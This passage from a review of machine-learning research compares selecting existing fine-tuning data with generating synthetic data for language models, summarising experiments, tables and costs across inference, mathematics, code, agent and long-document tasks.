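The researchers also separated two possible reasons for TrueTeacher's better results, its more realistic summaries and its more accurate labels. When FLAN-PaLM relabelled the Falsesum examples, the average score over all the tests rose from 80.8 to 85.3. When the researchers kept TrueTeacher's summaries but flipped enough labels to match Falsesum's error rate, the score was 85.5. With both the better summaries and the better labels, it was 86.4. Either one alone brought most of the improvement, and having both added only about a point. Filtering out doubtful labels made TrueTeacher's data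 more accurate but, unlike the eight-vote filter on complex NLI pairs, did not improve the student model.

### Mathematics, code and agents

No study published in 2026 appears to have repeated the Stacey design in mathematics, code or agent tasks, comparing selected and generated examples on OOD tests under a fixed budget. Several studies match part of the design.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study both approaches, but in separate experiments on small models. Epiplexity is a measure of how much structure a model can extract from data. They estimate it by comparing the loss on each piece of text when the model first saw it with the loss of the final model on the same text:

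$$S \approx \sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{1}{P_i(X_i)} - \log\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(X_i)}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the model when it reads text $X_i$. Repetitive text scores low because the loss falls immediately, and so does random noise, because the loss never falls.

For selection, the researchers pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, favoring kinds of text with a higher expected gain in S. The model averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks it had not trained for, against 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with an earlier selection method. For generation, they rewarded one copy of GPT-2 for writing text that raised S for another copy, then fine-tuned the second copy on seven language tasks. Its average score was 76.7, against 73.9 with no generated text and 76.0 with text from an unrewarded generator. Most of the 2.8-point gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical,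 on which the score of the model without generated text varied widely between runs. With equal numbers of tokens, the generated text did about as well as real web text, and mixtures of the two did better than either.

In mathematics, *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared 21 sources of questions. The best source of model-written questions averaged 58.8 on the mathematics tests and the best source of human-written questions averaged 58.5, so among the best sources it made little difference who wrote the questions. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut 11.4 million existing problems down to about 460,000, keeping those that a small model failed all four times and a stronger model solved at least once in five tries. They then had a teacher model write new solutions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.1% on nine mathematics tests after training on this set, and 53.4% after training on a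 ready-made set of 719,000 examples. Different teachers wrote the solutions in the two sets, so the gap cannot be attributed to selection alone.

The difference between generated and real tasks is easier to see in code. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to fix software bugs, using both real bugs from GitHub and bugs that a program or a model inserted on purpose. On average, a fix for a real bug changed 138 lines in 3.7 files, and a fix for an inserted bug changed 19 lines in one file. The inserted bugs were easier to solve, so the teacher model produced 9,100 usable solutions for them and 5,010 for the real ones. Adding the inserted bugs to the training data raised the share of bugs the student model could fix on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real GitHub issues. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that inserted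 bugs differ from the problems users report, and notes that recent work mixes them with real tasks instead of replacing those tasks.

The largest comparison of sources concerns agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on 95 sources of tasks, with 10,000 worked solutions each. Of the four best sources, two were synthetic and two were questions people had posted online. The model trained on the best synthetic source, inserted software bugs, scored 32.3% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. The model trained on a source of human questions about computer use scored 13.3% and 10.9%. Each kind of task helped most on the benchmark that resembled it.

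Raoof and colleagues then tested rewriting tasks and selecting tasks in separate experiments. Having a model add constraints to the tasks or make them harder did not reliably beat leaving them unchanged. Keeping the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest answers raised the average score over three benchmarks from 14.1% with random selection to 17.4%. But keeping those with the shortest answers also beat random selection, at 16.0%, so difficulty cannot fully explain the gain.

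The researchers set aside five other benchmarks and used them only after these experiments, so none of the comparisons between task sources has an OOD result. Their final model, Qwen3-32B trained on 100,000 examples, scored higher than the untuned model on all five. Its score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a test of medical record tasks and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a test of financial research. Fine-tuning lowered scores on the harder NLI tests, where the untuned models could already do the task.

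## Experiments that test selection methods on other data and benchmarks

The language-inference experiments compared selection methods on one model and mostly on one task. A method that did best there, or in the paper that introduced it, may not do best with a different model, pool or budget. Several teams have checked this by rerunning published methods side by side under new conditions. They usually fine-tune on general instruction data, which mixes many kinds of request, and test on benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and chat. These are OOD tests in a loose sense, because most of the training examples look little like any one benchmark, but a large mixture usually contains some similar examples.

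### One model and four source datasets

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, on parts of four datasets: Dolly, Alpaca, 88,000 examples from FLAN, and 196,000 that ChatGPT had produced by rewriting questions. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples using AlpaGasus judge ratings, DEITA, IFD, or a rule that keeps the longest answers. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same sizes with three seeds. Across more than 60 configurations, none of the four methods consistently beat random selection.

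On Dolly, IFD gave the best results on AlpacaEval with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a pilot with 5,000 examples would have led a developer to pick the wrong method for 10,000. Some of this reversal may be noise, because any two sets of 10,000 examples from Dolly's 15,000 share at least 5,000, which limits how much the methods can differ. Only DEITA beat random selection on AlpacaEval in every configuration, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples.

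The ranking of selection methods also varied by benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but did much better on the average of seven knowledge and reasoning tests. The MMLU ranking means little, because the reported scores for 1,000 selected examples all lie between 34.3% and 35.4%. The conflict between AlpacaEval and IFEval is more worrying, since both are meant to measure how well a model follows instructions. IFEval checks requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. Results on the two were weakly correlated at 1,000 examples, and the correlation was close to negative at the largest budget. On a third instruction-following test, LLMBar, training on the whole dataset beat both selected and random subsets.

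Diddee and Ippolito also drew random sets from the examples that no method had chosen. In most tests, these sets produced worse models than the selected data did. The methods therefore seem to find better-than-average examples, but a random set drawn from all the data contains enough of them to perform about as well.

### Pools of a million examples or more

Ivison and colleagues ran seven selection methods on their pool of 5.8 million examples and on a sample of 200,000 from it. For each of seven benchmarks, they selected 10,000 examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, AlpacaEval, HumanEval (writing Python functions), and two tests of answering questions about a given passage, SQuAD in English and TydiQA in several languages. "Balanced" random selection draws equally from each source dataset until that dataset runs out of examples.

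| Method | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Embedding similarity (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embedding similarity (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Four of the seven methods did worse with the larger pool, two improved, and LESS needed too much compute to run on it. A likely reason for the declines is that the 10,000 selected examples are 5% of the small pool but only 0.17% of the large one. A rule that takes the top 0.17% by perplexity or IFD selects the most extreme examples, where a flawed score is most likely to reflect something other than usefulness. A rule that looks for similar examples finds closer matches in a larger pool.

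The average scores are sensitive to the choice of embedding model and to results on a few benchmarks. Two of the methods apply the same rule with different embedding models, but with the larger pool the GTR version improved by 4.3 points on average and the NV-Embed-v2 version fell by 1.1. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval, where the GTR version rose from 16.7 to 43.8 and the NV-Embed-v2 version fell from 24.0 to 10.9. About 85% of the improvement in RDS+ also came from two benchmarks, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues ran each selection method only once, although the 9.4-point gap between RDS+ and balanced random selection is too large to be explained by random seeds.

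IFD did worse than random selection in both columns, but it has done better elsewhere. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) selected 5% of a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4. Averaged over eight benchmarks, IFD beat random selection by 46.9 to 43.0 with Llama-3.1-8B and by 56.8 to 49.7 with Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of that advantage came from GSM8K, where the Qwen model trained on random data scored 33.1% and all the other Qwen versions scored at least 77%. Without GSM8K, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. *T-SHIRT* also computed IFD differently from the other study, using the ratio of perplexities from GPT-2, a very small model. Its pool had a single source, so IFD could not shift the mix towards ChatGPT conversations as it did in the larger pool.

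*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested selection methods that need no outside judge. Its lead author is Tingyu Xia, not the Mengzhou Xia behind LESS. The team selected 10,000 examples from two pools, OpenHermes and WildChat. OpenHermes has about a million examples, mostly model-written, from 16 sources, and WildChat supplied 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. The table gives the average score across tests of mathematics, reasoning, code, knowledge and instruction following, and the random row is the mean of five random selections.

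| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
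| Long answers, by cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |

SelectIT has the model rate each example and adjusts the rating for the model's confidence. Cross-entropy keeps the examples with the highest total loss, which favours long answers because the total is not divided by length. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples unlike those already chosen, and ZIP favours text that compresses poorly. Cross-entropy came last on OpenHermes with both models but beat the random average on WildChat with both. The rule that keeps long answers within each cluster beat random selection by 2 to 3 points with Llama 3 but not with Qwen2, and Xia, Yu and colleagues suggest that weaker base models gain most from long texts.

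They also report that no method was significantly better than random. Their test could hardly have detected a gain of a few points, because it compared scores pooled across benchmarks, and those scores range from about 30 to more than 80. The averages are better evidence. Only the rule that favours long answers beat the random average by more than 1.5 points in any column. More recently, *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) found that random selection of 10,000 examples for Qwen2.5-7B beat every selection method except the one the paper introduced.

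### Selecting for tasks outside the query set

RDS+ performed best in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, where it selected data using a query set of examples similar to those in each test. Developers who can't predict users' questions don't have such a set, so the researchers also selected data using queries from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests that was not among their seven tests.

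This time they selected one dataset for all seven benchmarks. They took 326,000 examples for Llama 2 7B from the pool of 5.8 million, which they built from the sources of the Tülu 2 instruction dataset. They took 939,000 for Llama 3.1 8B from a newer pool of 4.8 million, built from the sources of Tülu 3. In the table, "targeted" means RDS+ with queries that resemble the tests.

| Benchmark | Tülu 2 pool: balanced random | Targeted | Arena Hard queries | Tülu 3 pool: balanced random | Targeted | Arena Hard queries |
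|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.5 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 21.8 | 35.2 | 36.2 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| BBH | 45.1 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 59.7 |
| TydiQA | 50.7 | 56.3 | 51.8 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 49.4 |
| HumanEval | 32.2 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.9 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 87.4 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.2 | 45.6 | 59.4 | 72.4 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
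| Average | 47.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 67.3 |

On the older pool, selecting data with the Arena Hard queries scored 50.4, nearly matching targeted selection at 50.9. Ivison and colleagues conclude that a high-quality query set leads to a data mixture that "generalizes well to unseen tasks". On the newer pool, the same method scored 67.3, almost 9 points below targeted selection and more than 7 below balanced random selection. They discuss only the targeted version for the newer pool.

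Even on the older pool, the whole advantage of the Arena Hard queries over balanced random selection came from GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Like Arena Hard, AlpacaEval tests chat requests and uses a judge model to grade the responses. On the other five benchmarks, the Arena Hard version averaged about 2 points below balanced random selection. On the newer pool, scores on those five fell by an average of 13 points, including losses of 19 on TydiQA and 21 on SQuAD, while AlpacaEval rose by 12.

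Some of the loss may come from answer format. The SQuAD score compares the wording of the model's answer with a reference, and in pilot runs models often lost points for correct answers that were too long. Data chosen to resemble difficult chat requests could easily encourage long answers. That would not explain the 5-point drop on MMLU. The experiment also cannot show why the newer pool did worse, because the base model, the pool and the number of selected examples all changed together.

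*Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) predicts, but does not test, that selecting for relevance to the developer's sample of the target may move the training set further from the real test if the sample differs from that test. This result fits that prediction. The paper also predicts that choosing difficult examples should help on OOD tests because easy ones contain more shortcuts, but this has less support.

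Targeted selection also had a smaller lead over balanced random selection on the newer pool, 1.4 points instead of 3.4. Without AlpacaEval, that lead would be about half a point.

### Coverage and the strength of random selection

A random sample keeps the pool's mix of topics and formats, while ranking examples by difficulty can concentrate the selection on a narrow part of the pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether this difference explains why random selection is hard to beat.

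*Rethinking Data Selection* first tests five difficulty scores, most of which come from work on classifiers. One is perplexity. Two others, confidence and variability, are the average and spread of the probability that the model gives the correct answer during training. Low confidence or high variability marks an example as difficult. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets and tested them on questions from the same datasets. Random selection was often the best method. An earlier abstract, listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, said that difficulty scores "always fall behind random selection". The later version makes a more cautious claim, since variability was among the best methods on one dataset with both models.

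To measure coverage, the researchers grouped the pool into clusters by embedding and compared P(j), the share of the pool in cluster j, with Q(j), the share of the selected set in the same cluster. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

which is 0 when the shares match and at most log 2, about 0.69. If half the pool lies in each of two clusters and the selected set comes entirely from one of them, the divergence is 0.22. Random selection always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and subset sizes, divergence and accuracy had rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90, so sets that resembled the pool more closely gave higher accuracy.

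Part of that correlation comes from subset size. A subset with 75% of the pool must resemble the pool more closely than one with 1%, and it also contains 75 times as many examples. Differences in size would therefore produce a negative correlation even if coverage had no effect. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

Their own selection method tests coverage more directly. It divides the pool into as many clusters as the budget has examples and draws one example at random from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, with OLMo 2 7B and tests from outside the mixture. With 1% of the data, or 500 examples, the results were:

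| Method | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| Coverage | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Highest variability | 61.6 | 7.5 | 14.9 |

Selecting data by two difficulty scores severely hurt the model's performance on BBH and HumanEval but not on MMLU. MMLU requires only the letter of the right option, whereas the other two require written reasoning or working code, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the damage. Selecting for high perplexity tends to favour examples with very short answers, which may be why the model stopped producing longer ones. With 5% of the data or more, performance on BBH recovered for the difficulty scores, and variability beat the coverage method there at 5%.

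The coverage method beat random selection by an average of 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.4 on BBH and 0.9 on HumanEval across budgets from 1% to 25%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 0.9 points is between one and two problems. The researchers' claim that coverage "outperforms all methods" on this mixture is too strong, since random selection scored 36.5 on HumanEval at the 5% budget and coverage scored 31.8.

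Xia, Yu and colleagues reached a similar view by adding clustering to four of their scores, so that they selected high-scoring examples from every cluster. On OpenHermes, this improved the results of cross-entropy selection by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2, but made little difference to SelectIT. All four clustered versions remained below the random average with both models. In these experiments, restoring coverage mostly reduced the harm caused by selecting on the score. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its diversity measure correlated at 0.97 with the performance of instruction-tuned models, and a selection rule that maximises the measure beat existing methods in its tests.

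Selecting a sample that covers the pool helps on an OOD test only if the pool covers the test. If the target is narrow, matching the pool's proportions can be the wrong aim. For example, if 1% of a pool is mathematics and the target is GSM8K, a representative sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 mathematics examples.

### When the target is known

Defenders of selection can argue that the most discouraging results come from methods that don't use information about the model's intended use. Diddee and Ippolito themselves suggest that selection may be more reliable when the developer knows the test distribution or task.

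The results for LESS support this. Xia, Yu and colleagues wanted a general-purpose model, so they gave LESS a query set of 1,000 random examples from the pool in place of a target task. LESS did worse than random selection in three of the four settings and tied in the other. With real target examples, it beat balanced random selection by 2 points on the pool of 200,000 in the Ivison experiments. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) proposes a simpler way to use a few target examples. The method fine-tunes the model on them, finds the pool examples whose predictions changed most, and trains on those. In most of the experiments, this gave a lower test loss than earlier methods.

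A known target can also help when the pool is narrow. Zhang and Gross report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.5% on GSM8K's test set after fine-tuning on 10% of the training set chosen by Data Whisperer, an earlier selection method, compared with 65.7% after fine-tuning on a random 10%. Both the pool and the test come from GSM8K, so this gain is in-distribution.

With the larger pool of 5.8 million examples, RDS+ improved and the untargeted scores got worse. Ivison and colleagues also varied the number of selected examples from 10,000 to 2.5 million, and RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size. With more than a million selected examples, it beat training on the entire pool, so selection can improve the final model as well as save compute.

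This reply addresses a narrower question than transfer to unfamiliar tasks. When the query set comes from the same source as the test, the method selects training data for that test from a general pool. The test may differ from most of the pool, but it resembles the examples that guided the selection. The experiment with Arena Hard queries removed that advantage, and the benefit remained only on similar kinds of tests and on GSM8K.

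### What scoring costs

Scoring a data pool takes compute that a developer could use for training. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the dollar costs of scoring and training, using rented machines and commercial prices for the judge model.

| Dataset | Judge ratings | DEITA | IFD | Training on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | 3.70 | 9.98 | 32.07 | 5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 12.66 | 33.80 | 111.15 | 15.60 |
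| FLAN (88,000) | 21.46 | 57.20 | 188.20 | 28.60 |
| Evol-Instruct (200,000) | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |

Computing IFD took two to seven times as much compute as training on everything, though this depends heavily on the implementation. IFD took 855 minutes for Alpaca on eight GPUs, while Fu and colleagues, using GPT-2, scored a dataset of the same size in about 12 minutes on one GPU. Other methods need a lot of compute in any implementation. Xia, Yu and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight GPUs for DiverseEvol, and abandoned another method that would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

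The compute needed to score a fixed pool hardly depends on how many examples the developer then selects. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring a pool of P examples with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on P/3 examples. For the pool of 5.8 million examples, that equals training on about 1.9 million, or roughly 190 times the compute of training on a selected set of 10,000. At 326,000 selected examples, the ratio falls to about 6, which is roughly where RDS+ began to beat random selection at equal total compute. Smaller models can also do the scoring. When Ivison and colleagues changed the model that computed the embeddings, Qwen 2.5 1.5B selected examples about as well as models of up to 70 billion parameters.

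Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted the compute used for scoring as part of the budget. Methods that need little compute, such as BM25, usually performed best. BM25 scores examples by the words they share with the query set and runs on an ordinary processor. They estimate that perplexity scoring becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and gradient methods such as LESS at about 10 times. Scores that take more compute also make more sense for a developer who reuses them across several target tasks.

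### Agents that search for a selection rule

If no selection rule works best everywhere, a developer can search for a new one each time. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Curation-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can do that search. The main task is to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 for fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. An agent writes a selection script and submits the resulting dataset. A fixed program trains the model on it, tests the model on eight benchmarks and returns the scores. The agent then revises its script. Each session lasts ten rounds, and the agent's best score counts.

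| Training set | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples (ten draws) | 31.9 |
| 10,000 by D4 (removes near-duplicates, no target) | 32.0 |
| 10,000 by DSIR (matches the wording of the target tasks) | 32.5 |
| 10,000 by LESS | 33.6 |
| 10,000 by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| 10,000 by Claude Code, required to adapt a published method | 34.0 |
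| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

As in the language experiments, the methods that used information about the target did better than the one that did not. Claude Code matched LESS, and the 10,000 examples it selected did as well as 100,000 random ones. All the selected sets performed well below the full pool, so selection here reduced training compute but did not produce the best model.

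Without further instructions, the agents mostly adjusted how many examples to take from each source. Only 27% of Claude Code's rounds tried a new kind of rule. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method in every round, that share rose to 67%, and the best session reached 34.9. The rule from that session dropped the examples with the highest loss, which were likely to be noisy, and then kept the remaining high-loss examples. Similar difficulty rules did badly in the coverage experiments, but this result came from one unusually good session. Sessions under this instruction ranged from 32.6 to 34.9.

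After every round, the agents saw their scores on the same eight benchmarks that determined the final score. A developer facing unfamiliar tasks would not have this feedback. Taking the best of ten random draws gives 32.5 instead of 31.9, so lucky draws alone could account for about a third of Claude Code's gain of 1.8 points. Repeated feedback could also lead an agent to a mixture that suits those eight tests in particular. Kang and colleagues recommend held-out evaluations for datasets that agents select, but on this task they report no scores on benchmarks that the agents had not seen.

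Kang and colleagues also tried the agents on a different problem, choosing image-caption pairs for pretraining a small vision model. When each kept half the data, DSIR and D4 did no better than random selection (0.123 and 0.125, against 0.125), while Claude Code reached 0.166, above the 0.134 from training on everything. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer agents, since the same search procedure can produce a different rule for each problem. The procedure takes a lot of compute because every round includes a full training run, and ten rounds used about as much as LESS. It also needs a scored benchmark for each new problem, which a developer does not have for requests nobody has anticipated.

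## Experiments that replace existing data with generated data

A developer who lacks a good pool of existing data, or the money to build one, can have a model write the whole training set. To measure how this affects performance, researchers usually fine-tune one copy of a model on an existing dataset and another on generated examples, then test both on held-out questions from the existing dataset. This test shows how well generated data prepares a model for real questions, but it favors existing data because it is in-distribution for the first copy and out-of-distribution for the second. Only a few studies also test both copies on questions that are out-of-distribution for both.

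### Long documents

In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions about texts of 32,000 tokens, four times the length the models were built for. In MDQA, one paragraph among many contains the answer. In MuSiQue, the model must chain together three facts from different paragraphs. In a citation task from SummHay, it must find the two documents out of ten that support a given statement. All the tests use real examples.

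For each task, the researchers generated five training sets from the real one. In four of them, the facts that the model had to find either kept their real names and wording or were simplified, usually with four-character codes in place of names. The surrounding text in these four was either varied prose or a few repeated sentences such as "The grass is green". The fifth set was purely symbolic, with lists and tables of codes to look up. The scores below are for Llama 3 and measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

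| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Realistic facts, varied text | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Realistic facts, repeated text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Simplified facts, varied text | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Simplified facts, repeated text | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The best generated set scored 2 points below real data on the citation task, 4 below on MuSiQue and about 33 below on MDQA. With Mistral, the gap on MDQA was just as wide, but the best generated set scored higher than real data on MuSiQue, 0.23 to 0.20.

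Making the data more realistic did not reliably help. On MDQA, training on the most realistic set gave the worst result, and the model scored lower than it had before training. One possible reason is that a model can answer a question about a real person from memory, but has to search the text for a made-up code. On MuSiQue, though, training on simplified facts worked less well than training on realistic ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no single recipe works across tasks.

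Part of the gap comes from retrieval heads, the components of the model that find relevant tokens in the text and copy them into the answer. After training on real MuSiQue data, Llama 3 had 129 such heads, compared with 112 after training on a realistic generated set and 74 after training on the symbolic one. The more closely a model's heads matched those of the model trained on real data, the better it did on the real test. The heads also had to produce the right outputs. Replacing the outputs of 71 shared heads in the model trained on symbolic MDQA data with those from the model trained on real data raised its score from 0.48 to 0.73, while replacing the outputs of 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50. On MuSiQue, the same operation brought small gains at best and sometimes lowered the score.

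The gap between generated and existing data also varies by task in models that answer questions about images. In *SIMIT* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 2,000 examples it had generated improved by 7% to 79% as much as it did with 2,000 human-annotated examples, depending on the benchmark.

### A rebuilt post-training set

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaced an entire general-purpose fine-tuning set with generated data. The experiment used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data, including 939,000 fine-tuning examples. The researchers prompted the finished model with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model had seen that marker only in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, so it tended to write a question and an answer like those it had trained on. Basic filtering left about 930,000 examples.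 The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B from its pretrained state, once on the original set and once on the generated one.

On eight standard benchmarks, the rebuilt set beat the original by 2 to 5 points on three, including GSM8K, and came within a point of it on three more. It scored 3.7 points lower on MATH (17.1% against 20.8%) and 16 points lower on IFEval, the instruction-following test (50.3% against 66.2%). Excluding IFEval, the rebuilt set was ahead by just under a point on average, with about a third fewer tokens.

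These benchmarks are broad and don't closely resemble either training set, so most of them are OOD tests in the same loose sense as those used for general selection methods. IFEval may be an exception, because Barbero and colleagues suspect that their method generated too few examples aimed at it, which suggests that the original mixture had more. They also found that the model was more likely to repeat examples that appeared in several versions or resembled its earlier training data, so sampling from it could easily miss rarer kinds of request.

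The result is limited evidence about generated data in general, because many of the generated examples were near copies of the originals. In one, the model reproduced an arithmetic question with the same numbers, correct option and explanation, changing only the wrong options. Barbero and colleagues were therefore partly training on the original dataset, and a developer could not repeat this without a model that had already learned from such a dataset.

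### A little human data

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, compared human and synthetic training data on in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. Their tasks were fact verification, where a model judges whether a passage supports a claim, and answering questions about a passage. They kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced a growing share of the human examples with ones that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same passages. When they didn't specify a label, GPT-3.5 wrote true claims about 90% of the time, so they had to specify the label for it to write toward.

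On in-distribution tests, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones reduced performance only slightly on most of the eight datasets, but replacing the last 10% caused a sharp drop. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human examples was reliably better than including none. On WANLI, adding 200 human examples to a generated set helped as much as adding about 17,000 more generated ones, but on FEVER the median estimate was only 237 generated examples.

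For the OOD test, they trained Llama 3 8B on two fact-verification datasets and tested it on a third.

| Share of training data generated | Tested on WANLI | Tested on FEVER | Tested on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0 | 83.0 | 71.8 |
| 25% | 67.6 | 80.6 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 65.9 | 79.2 | 69.8 |
| 75% | 64.8 | 78.9 | 66.4 |
| 100% | 64.4 | 76.0 | 64.4 |

Human data was better here too, by 5.6 to 7.4 points, but the sharp drop from removing the last of the human data disappeared. Going from 75% to 100% generated data lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, about the same as each earlier step. Ashok and May infer that a little human data has an outsized effect only when it comes from the same source as the test data.

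A likely explanation is that a few human examples teach the student the conventions of a particular test. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 36.2% to 13.6% when the last 10% of human data was replaced. One of two looser measures, based on whether one answer appears inside the other, stayed at 58.2%. Answers that are correct but too long would produce this pattern, and the generated answers in the training data were longer than the human ones. Length can't be the full explanation, because every measure fell on two other question-answering sets.

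This OOD result conflicts with that of Hosseini and colleagues, whose generated language-inference data covered many kinds of text and beat human-made datasets on new tests. Ashok and May's generator used the same passages as the human data, so it added no new topics to offset its disadvantages. The "human" data also included WANLI, which is partly model-written.

### Budgets and mixing ratios

Generated examples cost so little that a developer with a fixed budget may learn more from comparing equal spending than equal numbers of examples. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared equal spending in *Human or Synthetic?*. They estimated that a human-annotated example costs $1.30 and a generated one 1 to 2 cents, so $100 buys 76 human examples or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 generated ones. To generate the data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations or posts and two candidate responses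 to each, and a larger model chose the better response. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first by supervised fine-tuning on the better responses and then with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

The models were tested on chat requests and on summarising Reddit posts, using human-made test sets. A judge model compared each response with the human reference, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model won. In chat, generated data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook it for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. In summarisation, human data never caught up, even though it came from the same source as the test set. Llama 3.1 8B won 59% of comparisons after training on 10,000 human examples and at most 72% after training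 on generated data.

The scores depend on the judge, though, and judges can favour model-written text. Schaffelder and Gatt (*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, 2025) found that two Llama models strongly preferred model-written news summaries to human ones. Banerjee and colleagues used a different model as their judge and checked it against two of the researchers on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests the judge is generally reliable, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate bias.

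In this experiment, each mixture put 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget into human data. None of the mixtures beat the better of the two pure sources, and several did worse than both. This doesn't contradict Ashok and May, whose most striking gains came from adding human examples to sets that had almost none, because every mixture here had at least about 9,500 human examples.

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models, an older open family with up to 12 billion parameters, on mixtures with up to 50% generated data. They conclude that up to 20% generated data is safe and that damage accelerates beyond 30%. All their tests were in-distribution.

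The design does not support such general thresholds. Each model generated its own data, and nobody filtered it. The main model solves only 24.1% of GSM8K problems, so most of its generated solutions were probably wrong. Each generated example also replaced a real one, so the experiment can't separate the harm of adding generated data from the harm of losing real data. The threshold may therefore only describe how many bad examples it takes to harm a weak model.

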